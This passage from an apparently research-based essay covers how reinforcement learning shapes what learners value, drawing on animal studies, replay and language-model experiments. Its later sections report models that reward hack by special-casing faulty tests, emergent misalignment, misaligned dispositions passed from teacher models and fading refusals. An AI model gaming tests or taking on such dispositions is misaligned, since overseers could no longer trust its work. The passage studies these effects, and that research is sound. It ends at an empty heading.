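The argument can also be made informally. Training makes whatever earns more reward more common. An agent that works out what will be rewarded should earn at least as much reward as one that simply tries to do the task, and more whenever what is rewarded differs from what the task requires. If people supply the reward, small differences are common because people make mistakes. The agent can discover the advantage without trying anything exotic, because considering what the rater will like can gain it a little reward on thousands of ordinary tasks. On this view, the way credit is assigned can delay the shift towards such agents but not prevent it.

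Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, and that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim. The first reply works only if the reward and the task coincide exactly, and his critics deny that they do. They answer the second by pointing out that people care a great deal about having healthy children and grandchildren, and might care even more after further selection. The selection argument seems right about the direction of the pressure, but that alone doesn't determine how long the change will take.

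Suppose an agent can handle each task in two ways, and the reward-seeking way earns 0.01 more on average. With a policy gradient, each update raises that way's score by an average of:

learning rate × p × (1 − p) × 0.01

Here p is the probability that the agent uses it. With a learning rate of 0.1, p takes about 108,000 updates to rise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and about 10 million to get there from 0.01 per cent. A tenfold larger advantage would make both changes ten times faster. So two agents under the same pressure could finish training with very different motives because one started out thinking about reward more often.

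### Simple policies first

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory of when a learner abandons a simple policy for a better one. It draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that applies to models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights do the same thing. They analyse an idealised learner that spreads its bets over all possible weights and shifts them as evidence comes in. It favours regions of weights with a low score:

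score = n × regret + λ × log n

Here n is the number of episodes of experience, and regret is how far a policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. It is low if a large volume of nearby weights performs almost equally well. A simple policy can have the better score early on despite earning less. But n grows faster than log n, so a policy with lower regret eventually overtakes it, roughly when:

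n ÷ log n = difference in λ ÷ difference in regret

To see whether ordinary training behaves like this, Elliott and colleagues used REINFORCE to train a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese in an open 11-by-11 grid. In some levels the cheese was in the top left corner, and in others it could be anywhere. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner, and picked up the cheese if it could do so on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The mouse's behavior stayed at each stage for a long time and then changed quickly. Over 25 runs with one group of settings, the average estimates of λ for the three stages were 29.5, 125.5 and 328.3.

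The first two estimates differ by 96. If the regrets of two such policies differed by 0.1, the formula would put the switch at about 8,700 episodes, and if they differed by 0.01, at about 112,000. These regrets are invented for illustration, and real training may not switch when the ideal learner would. But under the formula, the learner needs more experience to switch when two policies differ less in reward, so no fixed amount of training is enough for every pair.

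If pursuing the cheese and pursuing the corner earn the same reward throughout training, nothing pushes the learner to switch from one to the other. This happens when the cheese is always in the corner, as it was for the maze agent that Turner's group studied. Goal misgeneralization can also result from stopping training too soon. An agent whose training ended at the second stage would pursue the corner, although more training on the levels it had already seen could have taught it to pursue the cheese.

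The sequence of stages varied somewhat. Some agents skipped the corner stage when they trained on more varied levels and discounted distant rewards less. But an optimal policy had to lead to the cheese for all of the agents, so this gives some support to the view that broad training erases early differences.

The theory also supports that view because its formula contains no term for the credit-assignment rule, so two rules that train the same network on the same task should face the same trade-off between reward and complexity. However, Elliott and colleagues trained only with REINFORCE, so they didn't test this. How their ideal learner relates to gradient descent is also an open problem, and the main theorem requires that optimal policies almost always get the best return, which rules out many tasks that involve luck. Even for the ideal learner, different starting assumptions can delay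 a switch or eliminate it.

### Does life keep correcting desires?

Byrnes thinks that continued learning keeps pulling desires towards the reward function, both in people and in the brain-like AI he expects. If this goes too far, an AI's desires fit the reward function so closely that it exploits every flaw, which he calls over-sculpting. But if its designers stop the process early, they risk under-sculpting, where the AI keeps whatever desires it happened to acquire first. Avoiding reward optimization therefore means accepting some path dependence. Reward shapes desires only through what a learner actually does, feels or thinks about, which is why Byrnes can know about cocaine and still not want it.

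In an earlier essay, *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes applies the idea to childhood. He thinks people usually keep learning throughout life, rather than learning their habits as children and then getting stuck with them. As people move house, change jobs and fall in love, they try out many ways of living and keep those that suit their own reward circuits. A child who is obedient at home may therefore become a defiant adult.

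He also points out that parents control very little of a child's reward. They may praise the child a few times a day, and the child may not enjoy it. If the child finds defiant thoughts rewarding, those thoughts could bring reward 3,000 times a day, always at exactly the right moment.

Even a lifetime of training by reward wouldn't turn someone into a Q-learner. Byrnes thinks the brain favours whatever thought is most rewarding now, whether or not it is a plan that leads to more reward later. So the endpoint of learning in his account is different from the one in Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem for Q-learning.

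### What can twins show?

Byrnes's main evidence that childhood influences fade comes from studies of twins and adopted children. The simplest method compares identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Assuming that both kinds share their home environment to the same extent, researchers divide the variation in a trait into three parts:

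genes = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

shared environment = 2 × correlation for fraternal twins − correlation for identical twins

everything else = 1 − correlation for identical twins

If a trait's correlation is 0.5 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, genes account for 50 per cent of the variation, shared environment for none, and everything else for the other 50 per cent. According to Byrnes's review *Heritability*, this is roughly what studies find for most adult traits in developed countries. Shared environment matters more for traits measured in childhood, which fits the idea that later experience overwrites what children learn at home.

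The formula can miss a real effect of the home if genes act in combination. Suppose genes acting separately account for 30 per cent of the variation, pairs of genes acting together for 20 per cent and the home for 5 per cent. Fraternal twins share only about a quarter of the pairs, so the correlations would be 0.55 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, and the formula would put the home's share at −5 per cent. Byrnes therefore relies on adoption studies for this point. In those studies, biological siblings usually grow up about equally similar whether or not they were raised together.

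This is fairly good evidence that ordinary differences in upbringing have little lasting effect on broad personality traits, but it doesn't show that the effects of childhood accidents fade. If a dog bites one twin, who then avoids dogs for life, that difference between the twins counts as part of "everything else", which makes up about half of the total and also includes measurement error, luck and biological chance. Byrnes notes that researchers who measured particular differences between siblings, such as their parents' treatment of them or their choice of friends, found no effects distinguishable from zero. But a one-off fright probably wouldn't show up in such measurements, especially if it affected different children differently.

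The studies also can't separate the reward function from the learning rule, because identical twins have the same genes for both. If twins raised apart come to want similar things, it might be because their brains reward the same things or because they assign credit in the same way. Moore and Shenk (2016) stress that heritability describes variation across a population, not what causes a trait in one person. If everyone assigned credit by the same rule, that rule could be essential to what each person comes to want without explaining any of the differences between them.

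### Desires that stay put

Some adult traits do depend strongly on the home or neighbourhood people grew up in. Byrnes cites studies that found that shared environment strongly affects which political party people identify with, but not how liberal or conservative they are. It also tends to have a lasting effect on religious affiliation, regional accent and education. The effect on education probably lasts because most people decide about college while they still live with their parents.

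Byrnes explains some of these cases by incomplete exploration. Someone raised in the town of Churubusco, Indiana, is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, because most Americans never consider it. By adulthood, nearly everyone has tried being dishonest or vain and found out how it feels, but a person can go through life without trying needlework and never learn that they would have loved it.

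The first condition of the convergence theorem predicts fairly well which childhood influences last. Experience can correct a desire for something people encounter often, but a desire for something they rarely try depends more on their history. This matters because many of the things people care about most are particular, such as a faith, a place or a craft, and a broad personality test would barely detect them.

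Phobias can last through repeated harmless encounters with the feared thing. Suppose a predictor in someone's brain predicts danger from spiders at a strength of 0.9, with a learning rate of 0.1. If each harmless spider counted as an outcome of 0, the prediction would fall to about 0.11 after 20 encounters. But in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes proposes that the prediction can itself trigger the fear reaction, which then serves as the outcome. The prediction and the outcome are then both 0.9, so there is no error to learn from, even after thousands of spiders. Changing the reaction may take carefully designed exposure therapy.

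He suggests that compassion lasts for a related reason. In his account, the brain learns to recognise other people from faces, voices and touch. This learning stops when nobody is there, but what the brain has learned still responds when someone thinks about an absent friend. People can therefore benefit repeatedly from letting down a friend who will never find out, without gradually losing their sympathy. If the learning continued in the friend's absence, the same rewards might weaken that sympathy.

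This part of his account is a hypothesis, and one reader of the essay doubted that innate social instincts explain so much. The reader argued that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw their suffering every day with little compassion. The reader thinks much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, and that people absorb it into their world-models before they come to feel it.

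## Does it matter whether updates come after each episode or in replayed batches?

A rat that falls ill once after tasting a food can avoid that taste at its next meal. Engineers usually let a language model write hundreds of answers before they update it. If brains learn from each event and language models learn from batches, accidents might have more influence on what an animal comes to want than on what a model does.

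### An irrelevant thought

Suppose a learner sometimes has a thought that has nothing to do with its task. The thought occurs in half of all episodes, and a reward of 1 arrives in half of all episodes, whether or not the thought occurred. After each episode, the learner credits the thought using two fixed baselines of 0.5:

credit = (thought − 0.5) × (reward − 0.5)

Here the thought counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. The credit is +0.25 if the thought and the reward both occurred or neither did, and −0.25 if only one did. These two cases are equally likely, so the average credit is zero. But the gains and losses rarely cancel exactly. After n episodes, the total is typically about 0.25 × √n away from zero, or 4 after 256 episodes.

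| What the learner does with 256 episodes | Typical change in the thought's weight |
|---|---|
| Averages the credits and makes one update | 0.016 |
| Makes a full-size update after each episode | 4 |
| Adds up the credits and makes one update | 4 |
| Makes an update 1/256 as large after each episode | 0.016 |

Waiting for a batch therefore doesn't protect the learner from accidental credit. Taking smaller steps does, but it also slows useful learning. Suppose another thought raises the chance of reward from 40 to 60 per cent. It gets an average credit of 0.05 per episode, or 12.8 over 256 episodes, which is about three times the typical accidental credit, whether the learner adds up the credits or averages them.

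The same thing can happen to an irrelevant sentence in a language model's answer, since GRPO gives every token the same advantage.

### When the learner acts on the change

The table assumes that the thought keeps occurring in half of all episodes. But a learner that updates after each episode behaves differently in the next one, so a thought that has gained credit may occur more often.

A simple example separates this feedback from step size. A pigeon has two habits, bobbing and turning, each with a strength of 1. It chooses each habit with a probability equal to that habit's share of the total strength. Food arrives whatever the pigeon does, and each delivery adds 1 to the strength of the habit the pigeon is performing. If the first delivery comes while it is bobbing, the probability of bobbing rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the next delivery is more likely to strengthen bobbing too. This process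 is known as a Pólya urn. After 256 deliveries, every possible split of the deliveries between the two habits is equally likely, so the pigeon is as likely to end up bobbing about 95 per cent of the time as about half the time.

Now suppose the pigeon's strengths stay fixed for all 256 deliveries and then change by the same total amount. Bobbing will have gained 128, give or take 8, so its share will typically be within about three percentage points of a half. The steps are equally large in both cases, but only the first pigeon's early luck affected its later behaviour.

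The runaway effect depends on the food continuing to strengthen behaviour. If the pigeon came to expect the food, the prediction error would shrink and neither habit would gain much more. But whichever habit was stronger by then would stay stronger.

### Superstitious pigeons

B. F. Skinner reported something like this in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food at regular intervals, usually every 15 seconds, regardless of what they did. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree on when they occurred. One bird turned anticlockwise around the cage, another thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

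Skinner explained this as a feedback loop. A bird happens to be doing something when the food arrives, so it tends to do it again, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrives. He found that one-minute intervals between feedings worked much less well than 15-second ones, partly because the bird has time to repeat the ritual many times without reward.

The order of events mattered for one of Skinner's birds, which hopped from side to side. When Skinner withheld the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped, and it began hopping again when the food returned. He then extinguished the hopping a second time, but when he brought the food back, the bird walked around the cage instead, and the hopping never reappeared. The bird picked up a different habit although the food and presumably the learning rule were the same.

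Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure but recorded what each bird did in every second between deliveries. Four pigeons got free food, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals averaging 8 seconds. Activities such as turning and wing-flapping differed between birds, but they mostly came soon after a delivery and rarely coincided with the next one. In the seconds just before food, all four birds came to peck at the wall that held the feeder.

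The way pecking took over is a serious problem for Skinner's explanation. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening. This behaviour coincided with food more often than any other, so the feedback loop should have strengthened it. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, although it hadn't pecked in any earlier session. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, calls the result a direct contradiction of Skinner's account.

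Pigeons naturally peck at food, so expecting food may be enough to make them peck. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this explained most of their results, but not why the birds pecked at the wall. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) later tested the competing explanations and favoured the view that the rituals grow out of the species' normal feeding behaviour. Skinner didn't accept that he had been mistaken. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he wrote that he had repeated the observation many times and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable.

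Some of Skinner's rituals were probably activities that normally follow food, which accidental reinforcement can't explain. The hopping is stronger evidence for accidental reinforcement, because it increased until the food came, and Staddon and Simmelhag accept that it belonged to the period just before food. Accidental reinforcement may therefore have some effect, but innate behaviour limits and often overrides it. Neither experiment tested whether the birds valued their rituals, for instance by making the food unappealing.

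### Replay in machines

An artificial learner can use the same experience more than once. In experience replay, it stores its experiences and learns from random samples of them. DeepMind's Atari-playing program DQN, which Mnih and colleagues described in 2015, kept its most recent million frames of play and sampled 32 experiences for each update.

Mnih and colleagues wanted to prevent the kind of feedback in the pigeon example. If a program currently tends to move left, most of its new experience will be about what happens on the left, and it may get stuck. Replay mixes in experiences from earlier versions of the program that behaved differently. Replay works with off-policy methods such as Q-learning, but plain REINFORCE would need a correction because its formula assumes that the current policy produced the data.

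Replay doesn't cancel chance correlations that are already in memory, though. In the example of the irrelevant thought, 2,560 new episodes would typically produce a total drift of about 13. If the learner instead went through the same 256 episodes ten times, each pass would add the same drift, for a total of about 40. A learner that corrects its own errors wouldn't drift without limit, but it would settle on whatever chance correlation its memory contained. So although replay weakens the feedback between behaviour and experience, it can strengthen the influence of the particular experiences being replayed.

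### Replay in the hippocampus

Brains replay experiences too. Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus are place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a certain spot. When the rat later rests or sleeps, these cells often fire again in the order of a path it has taken, or in reverse, and much faster than during the run.

Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule for which memories get replayed in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay* (2018). In their model, the brain favours the memory whose replay would do most to increase future reward:

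priority = gain × need

A memory's priority for replay is its gain multiplied by its need. Gain is how much better the animal would choose in a place after updating its estimates there. Need is how often it can expect to be in that place, with later visits counting for less. If replaying one memory would improve a rat's choice by 0.5, but the rat expects to be there only 0.1 times, the priority is 0.05. A memory with a gain of 0.1 has a priority of 0.2 if the rat expects to return twice. Under this rule, a dramatic event somewhere the animal will never go again gets less replay than a small discovery on its daily route.

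The rule also predicts the direction of replay. When a rat finds food, updating the step just before the food brings the most gain. Once replay has updated that step, updating the one before it brings some gain too, so the sequence runs backwards from the food. Before the rat sets off, need is greatest for the places just ahead, so the sequence runs forwards. In simulations, Mattar and Daw reproduced several patterns that other researchers had recorded in rats, including more backward replay after a reward increases. Their model calculates gain exactly, but a brain would have to estimate it somehow before doing the replay.

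There is direct evidence that credit can reach a memory during sleep. In 2015, Gaetan de Lavilléon, Karim Benchenane and colleagues monitored a place cell in sleeping mice and stimulated a reward pathway whenever the cell fired. When the mice woke up, they headed for the place that the cell represented, although they hadn't received any reward there. Rewarding the memory, or at least the firing of one of its cells, was enough to make the mice seek out the place.

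Brains therefore combine online and batch learning. An animal can change its behaviour after one event, before any sleep. An eligibility trace in the striatum fades within seconds, but replay can reactivate a pattern hours later and give it another chance to gain credit, so what an animal comes to want may depend on which memories its brain replays. This fits Byrnes's active-thought rule if remembered thoughts count as active.

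### Learning from one's own attempts

With language models, researchers can control the feedback between behaviour and experience. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce a fixed set of answers, often written by people or another model. In on-policy learning, it learns from answers it has just written, so each change to the model affects the data it learns from next. This kind of feedback made behaviour less predictable in the pigeon example, but in language models it seems to keep behaviour closer to the model's original behaviour.

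In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO, then tested the model on unrelated skills. GRPO improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, whereas SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In a simplified version of one of their experiments, a network is shown a handwritten 4 and has to name any even digit. At first it gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.2 and "5" a probability of 0.3. If it learns from its own rewarded answers in proportion to how often it gives them, it will move towards 0.71 for "4" and 0.29 for "8". If it learns instead from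 a fixed data set that labels every such picture "8", it will move towards 1 for "8". Both policies earn full reward, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.36 for the first and 1.61 for the second. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a policy gradient with a yes-or-no reward converges on the optimal policy closest to the starting one.

In the researchers' small network, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71 per cent in language models. They then trained the small network by SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to its original answers, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. SFT on the answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. So the answers a model learns from seem to matter more than the training procedure. The researchers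 didn't test learners like DQN, which collect new experience but also replay old experience.

#### How fresh must the data be?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Retaining by Doing* when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions. SFT on a larger model's answers raised the Llama model's score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering that average. REINFORCE raised the score less than GRPO did but also caused little forgetting, so GRPO's way of calculating the advantage did not explain the protection.

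Chen and colleagues also varied how often the model wrote new training answers. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. But when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. A learner can therefore update in large batches without forgetting much, provided it produces each batch after updating on the last one.

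They disagree with Shenfeld and colleagues about the cause, since KL divergence didn't always predict forgetting in their own experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that KL divergence isn't the whole explanation. In that study, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original model's internal circuits than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests another mechanism, in which learning to imitate the incidental style of the examples in a fixed data set can disturb older decisions, even if every example is correct. Its proof covers only a very simple model that produces a single token.

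#### Is it just the step size?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the reported forgetting comes from the settings people chose for SFT. When they used a lower learning rate and smaller batches in one of Shenfeld's later test set-ups, the model gained 1.03 points less on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier performance. In the case where Chen and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting, different settings let SFT match GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

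As with the irrelevant thought, the size of the steps can matter more than the type of learning. But step size doesn't account for the whole difference. Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that has seen the correct answer guides the model's own attempts. It worked across a wider range of learning rates than SFT. It gained 26.7 points on questions from American bar exams and lost 5.4 elsewhere, whereas SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

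Replay can also reduce forgetting in language models. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model learned a series of tasks while replaying its own answers to earlier ones. Without replay, its score for retaining earlier tasks was −13.93, where 0 means no loss. A replay budget of 1 per cent raised the score to −2.29, and 10 per cent raised it to −0.65.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several ways of keeping models up to date. It found that online reinforcement learning, which trains on fresh attempts, adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to noisy rewards.

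### From skills to dispositions

A model can keep its skills while its dispositions change, and most of these experiments measured skills. Chen and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues also tested whether models refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to trick them. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the forgetting occurred in tests where the model writes freely, including these safety tests. But an average over many tests can hide a change in one disposition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on partly harmful medical advice and found that a single overall score would have missed the resulting change.

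Refusals may also be fragile because of how engineers first taught them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) examines why refusals fade during later training, and looks for the cause in the fixed replies that models learn to imitate, including how unlikely and varied those replies are.

On-policy learning should mostly preserve or strengthen dispositions that a model already shows, because a model can't be rewarded for an answer it never gives. Training on fixed data can more easily instil a new disposition. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers some support. When a grader rewarded wrong answers in a narrow subject, reinforcement learning made models misbehave on unrelated questions too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect was stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models that had also had safety training. The paper suggests that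 a model's starting behaviour may matter more for on-policy learning than for supervised fine-tuning.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, more directly compared training on a model's own answers with training on another model's. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under an instruction that asked for wrong answers, then asked it unrelated questions under the same instruction. It gave misaligned replies 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own wrong answers, and 21.6 per cent of the time after training on another model's. Using a model's own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. The models produced all the answers before training, so the data was only approximately on-policy.

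On-policy learning offers much less protection when the teaching signal favours a bad disposition. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a teacher model to misbehave and used it to train a well-behaved student on harmless prompts. In the on-policy version, the student wrote every answer and the teacher only supplied a probability for each token. In tests with a Llama model, this raised the student's rate of misaligned answers from 6.7 per cent to 67.2 per cent. SFT on the teacher's answers, filtered to remove harmful ones, raised it to 57.6 per cent. Filtering the student's own answers before each update made little difference, so the teacher wasn't simply reinforcing rare bad answers. But a probability for every token carries far more information than a single reward, so an ordinary reward might transmit a disposition less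 easily.

The strength of the signal also matters. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on questions of value during training. Supervised fine-tuning largely set those stances, and later training on widely used preference datasets barely changed them. When the researchers built preference data with a much wider gap between the values of the preferred and rejected answers, preference training did override the earlier stances, and the result depended on the algorithm.

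Because of step size and feedback, large updates after single events should favour whatever happened to accompany a learner's early rewards, so two learners with the same rewards could come to value different things. Small updates over many varied episodes should favour whatever reliably accompanies reward, even if it doesn't help produce the reward. Replay should favour whatever appears in the episodes the learner stores or selects for replay. These predictions are largely untested. A direct test would give identical learners the same reward and total amount of learning, vary only when they update or what they replay, and then separate features that had always occurred together to see which ones each learner values.

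## Does it matter what a language model was thinking when it was rewarded?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can reward the same answers while changing the reasoning or instructions that accompany them. This is close to the experiment that would test Byrnes's active-thought rule in people, where the reward stays the same and only the thoughts differ. If only the rewarded answer mattered, these changes wouldn't affect what the model learns.

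### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to make a model cheat more by training it only on honest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems and the tests its code had to pass. One test in each problem was wrong, so code could pass them all only by treating that test's input as a special case. The researchers counted this as reward hacking, getting a good score in a way the designers didn't intend.

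The researchers first had the model write answers under an instruction to pass every test, adding special cases for incorrect tests if necessary. It cheated 28 per cent of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem and used a language model to select honest ones, then checked these by hand and removed two or three cheats it had missed. That left 146 honest answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers, either with the original instruction in the prompt or without it.

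On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the instruction cheated less than it had before training. The model trained without the instruction cheated significantly more than it had before, even though it had learned only from honest answers. It cheated nearly as much as a model trained with the instruction on nothing but cheats. One reader objected that this last comparison is misleading, because a model that sees the instruction during training may learn to cheat only when told to.

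The filter had removed answers that cheated, but not reasoning about cheating. The model mentioned the tests in its reasoning for half of the retained answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 per cent. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 as 20. The model wrote that it could add a condition to work around the error, but decided to write the correct code first and never added the condition. Most of the reasoning was much more innocent. In a random sample of ten, the researchers judged two suspicious and one borderline.

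This was supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning can work in a similar way. If an honest answer earns a reward of 1 and a cheat earns 0, REINFORCE also learns only from the honest answers, including their reasoning. The experiment is unusual because the model wrote its answers under an instruction that it no longer saw when it learned from them.

#### How honest answers can increase cheating

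Commenters suggested that training changes a model's reasoning more than its final answers, because its habits about final answers are firmer, and that the model then tends to act in line with the reasoning it has written. Suppose a model cheats only after thinking about how to pass the tests. Training could change both how often it has that thought and how often it acts on it.

| | Has the thought | Cheats after the thought | Cheats overall |
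|---|---|---|---|
| Model that rarely has the thought, before training | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Same model, after training | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Model that often has the thought, before training | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Same model, after training | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Both models become more honest once they have the thought, but the first has it three times as often, so it cheats more overall. The real results fit this pattern. Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the instruction. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. In every case the model still cheated more than it did after training with the instruction.

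The results from other models also count against a purely hidden cause. Models can sometimes pick up a trait from another model's text even when the text contains no visible sign of it, an effect called subliminal learning. The researchers expected subliminal learning not to carry over to a different base model, whereas the effect they observed did. The observed effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

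Training on the code alone, without the reasoning, would be a more direct check. If cheating still rose, the written thoughts couldn't be the explanation. The researchers agreed with commenters that this would be very informative, but the original experiment didn't include it. They also predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40 per cent in GPT-4o-mini and by 70 per cent in the other models. Until someone runs these checks, the evidence that the reasoning is the cause is good but circumstantial, and it comes from one small coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

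### Does the result support shard theory?

Turner, who suggested the experiment, said the result supported the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He thought the model had done the right thing partly for the wrong reasons, and that training had strengthened those reasons along with the behaviour.

Several commenters thought Turner was claiming too much. One pointed out that well before 2022, researchers had worried about models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Turner answered that those researchers tended to describe a trained model as trying to maximise reward, which he thinks is a mistake. Another reader added that thinking about cheating did nothing to earn a good score here, so the model had learned it more as a reflex than as a means to some hidden goal.

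One commenter had a different complaint, that the result simply follows from how policy gradients work. Reasoning consists of tokens, so an algorithm that gives every token in a successful answer the same credit will make the reasoning more likely too. The commenter still praised shard theory for explaining policy gradients to AI safety researchers, who the commenter thought needed the explanation. Someone else doubted that the researchers needed it, but thought shard theory had drawn attention to a neglected possibility, that careful use of reward could shape a model's values.

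The most useful objection separates two claims. The first is that rewarding an answer makes the model more likely to write the same line of reasoning again. The second is that it strengthens the internal computation that produced the answer. The first claim is close to certain, since the gradient acts directly on the written words. The second is less certain, because the gradient changes the weights in whatever way most easily makes those words more likely, and that could involve quite different circuits. The commenter believed both claims but thought the experiment tested only the first.

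The design of the experiment strengthens this objection. The model wrote its answers after being given an instruction to pass the tests, but it was then trained on those answers with the instruction removed. The weight changes depended on what the network computed during training, when the computation that had turned the instruction into thoughts about cheating wasn't running. The training built a tendency to have such thoughts without the instruction. This fits Turner's original wording less well than his 2022 correction, which says that an update can create an influence that wasn't there before.

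The experiment refutes the view that only rewarded behaviour matters if "behaviour" means the final code, at least for training this short. If it includes everything the model writes, the two sets of training examples differed only in their prompts, and the policy gradient had the expected effect. The result also doesn't threaten the convergence argument. The cheating appeared on the same kind of problem as in training, so a longer run in which the model attempted such problems itself and got no reward for cheating would probably remove it. One commenter proposed running ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards to see whether the cheating persisted, which would measure path dependence directly.

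#### Measuring what reward carries along

Work from late 2026 has tried to turn this sort of argument into measurements. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to predict how selection changes the average of a trait. If answers multiply in proportion to their reward, its simplest form is:

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

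Suppose half of a model's answers mention the tests, and these receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others receive 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the equation predicts that mentions will rise from 50 to 60 per cent, whether or not they help earn the reward. The paper simulates repeated GRPO updates in which the reward depends on an answer's quality and never on the trait. With the same reward function throughout, the trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when it was negatively correlated. It couldn't change if no answer displayed it.

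Hitchhiking probably doesn't explain the perfect-labels result. Answers that focused on passing the tests were presumably more likely to cheat, so the filter would have selected against such thoughts, and the model did become more honest when the instruction stayed in place. The increase came from removing the instruction. Without it, the model would rarely have thought about passing the tests, so training on answers full of such thoughts made them more frequent.

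Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It was written partly because most of the discussion so far has rested on qualitative arguments. The idea behind shard theory also remains in use. Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) suggests describing language models in terms of computations that influence their actions and gain or lose influence during training, because this language may match the training process better. This argument supports using the vocabulary more than it shows that the computations exist as separate parts.

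### When an instruction takes the credit

If removing an instruction can make a model absorb a bad habit, adding one might prevent it. Two papers from October 2025 tested this idea under the name inoculation prompting. The researchers left the bad answers in the training data but added an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, then removed it when they tested the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training examples included no instruction about either trait, the model showed both on unrelated questions. When each example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later replied in Spanish but in ordinary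 lower case.

As with the light and the tone, the training examples never separated the two features. The answers were identical in both cases, and a few words of instruction determined which feature the model learned.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. As in GRPO, the gradient pushes less on a token's score when the token is already likely. Suppose the model would normally begin in Spanish 1 per cent of the time, and the instruction raises this to 99 per cent. Training on a Spanish answer then produces a push of 0.99 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. Kamin's rats learned little about the light for a similar reason.

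In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. An instruction that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned that association. The instruction's wording was the same both times, so its effect must have come from what the model had learned to expect.

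The method also works on more harmful traits. Training on insecure code, reward hacking or even unpopular artistic tastes can cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated this effect in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples. However, a model inoculated while learning to write insecure code could still become broadly misaligned if a later prompt told it that it wrote insecure code. At least in that case, inoculation seems to have made the disposition depend on certain prompts instead of preventing the model from acquiring it.

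#### How well does it hold up?

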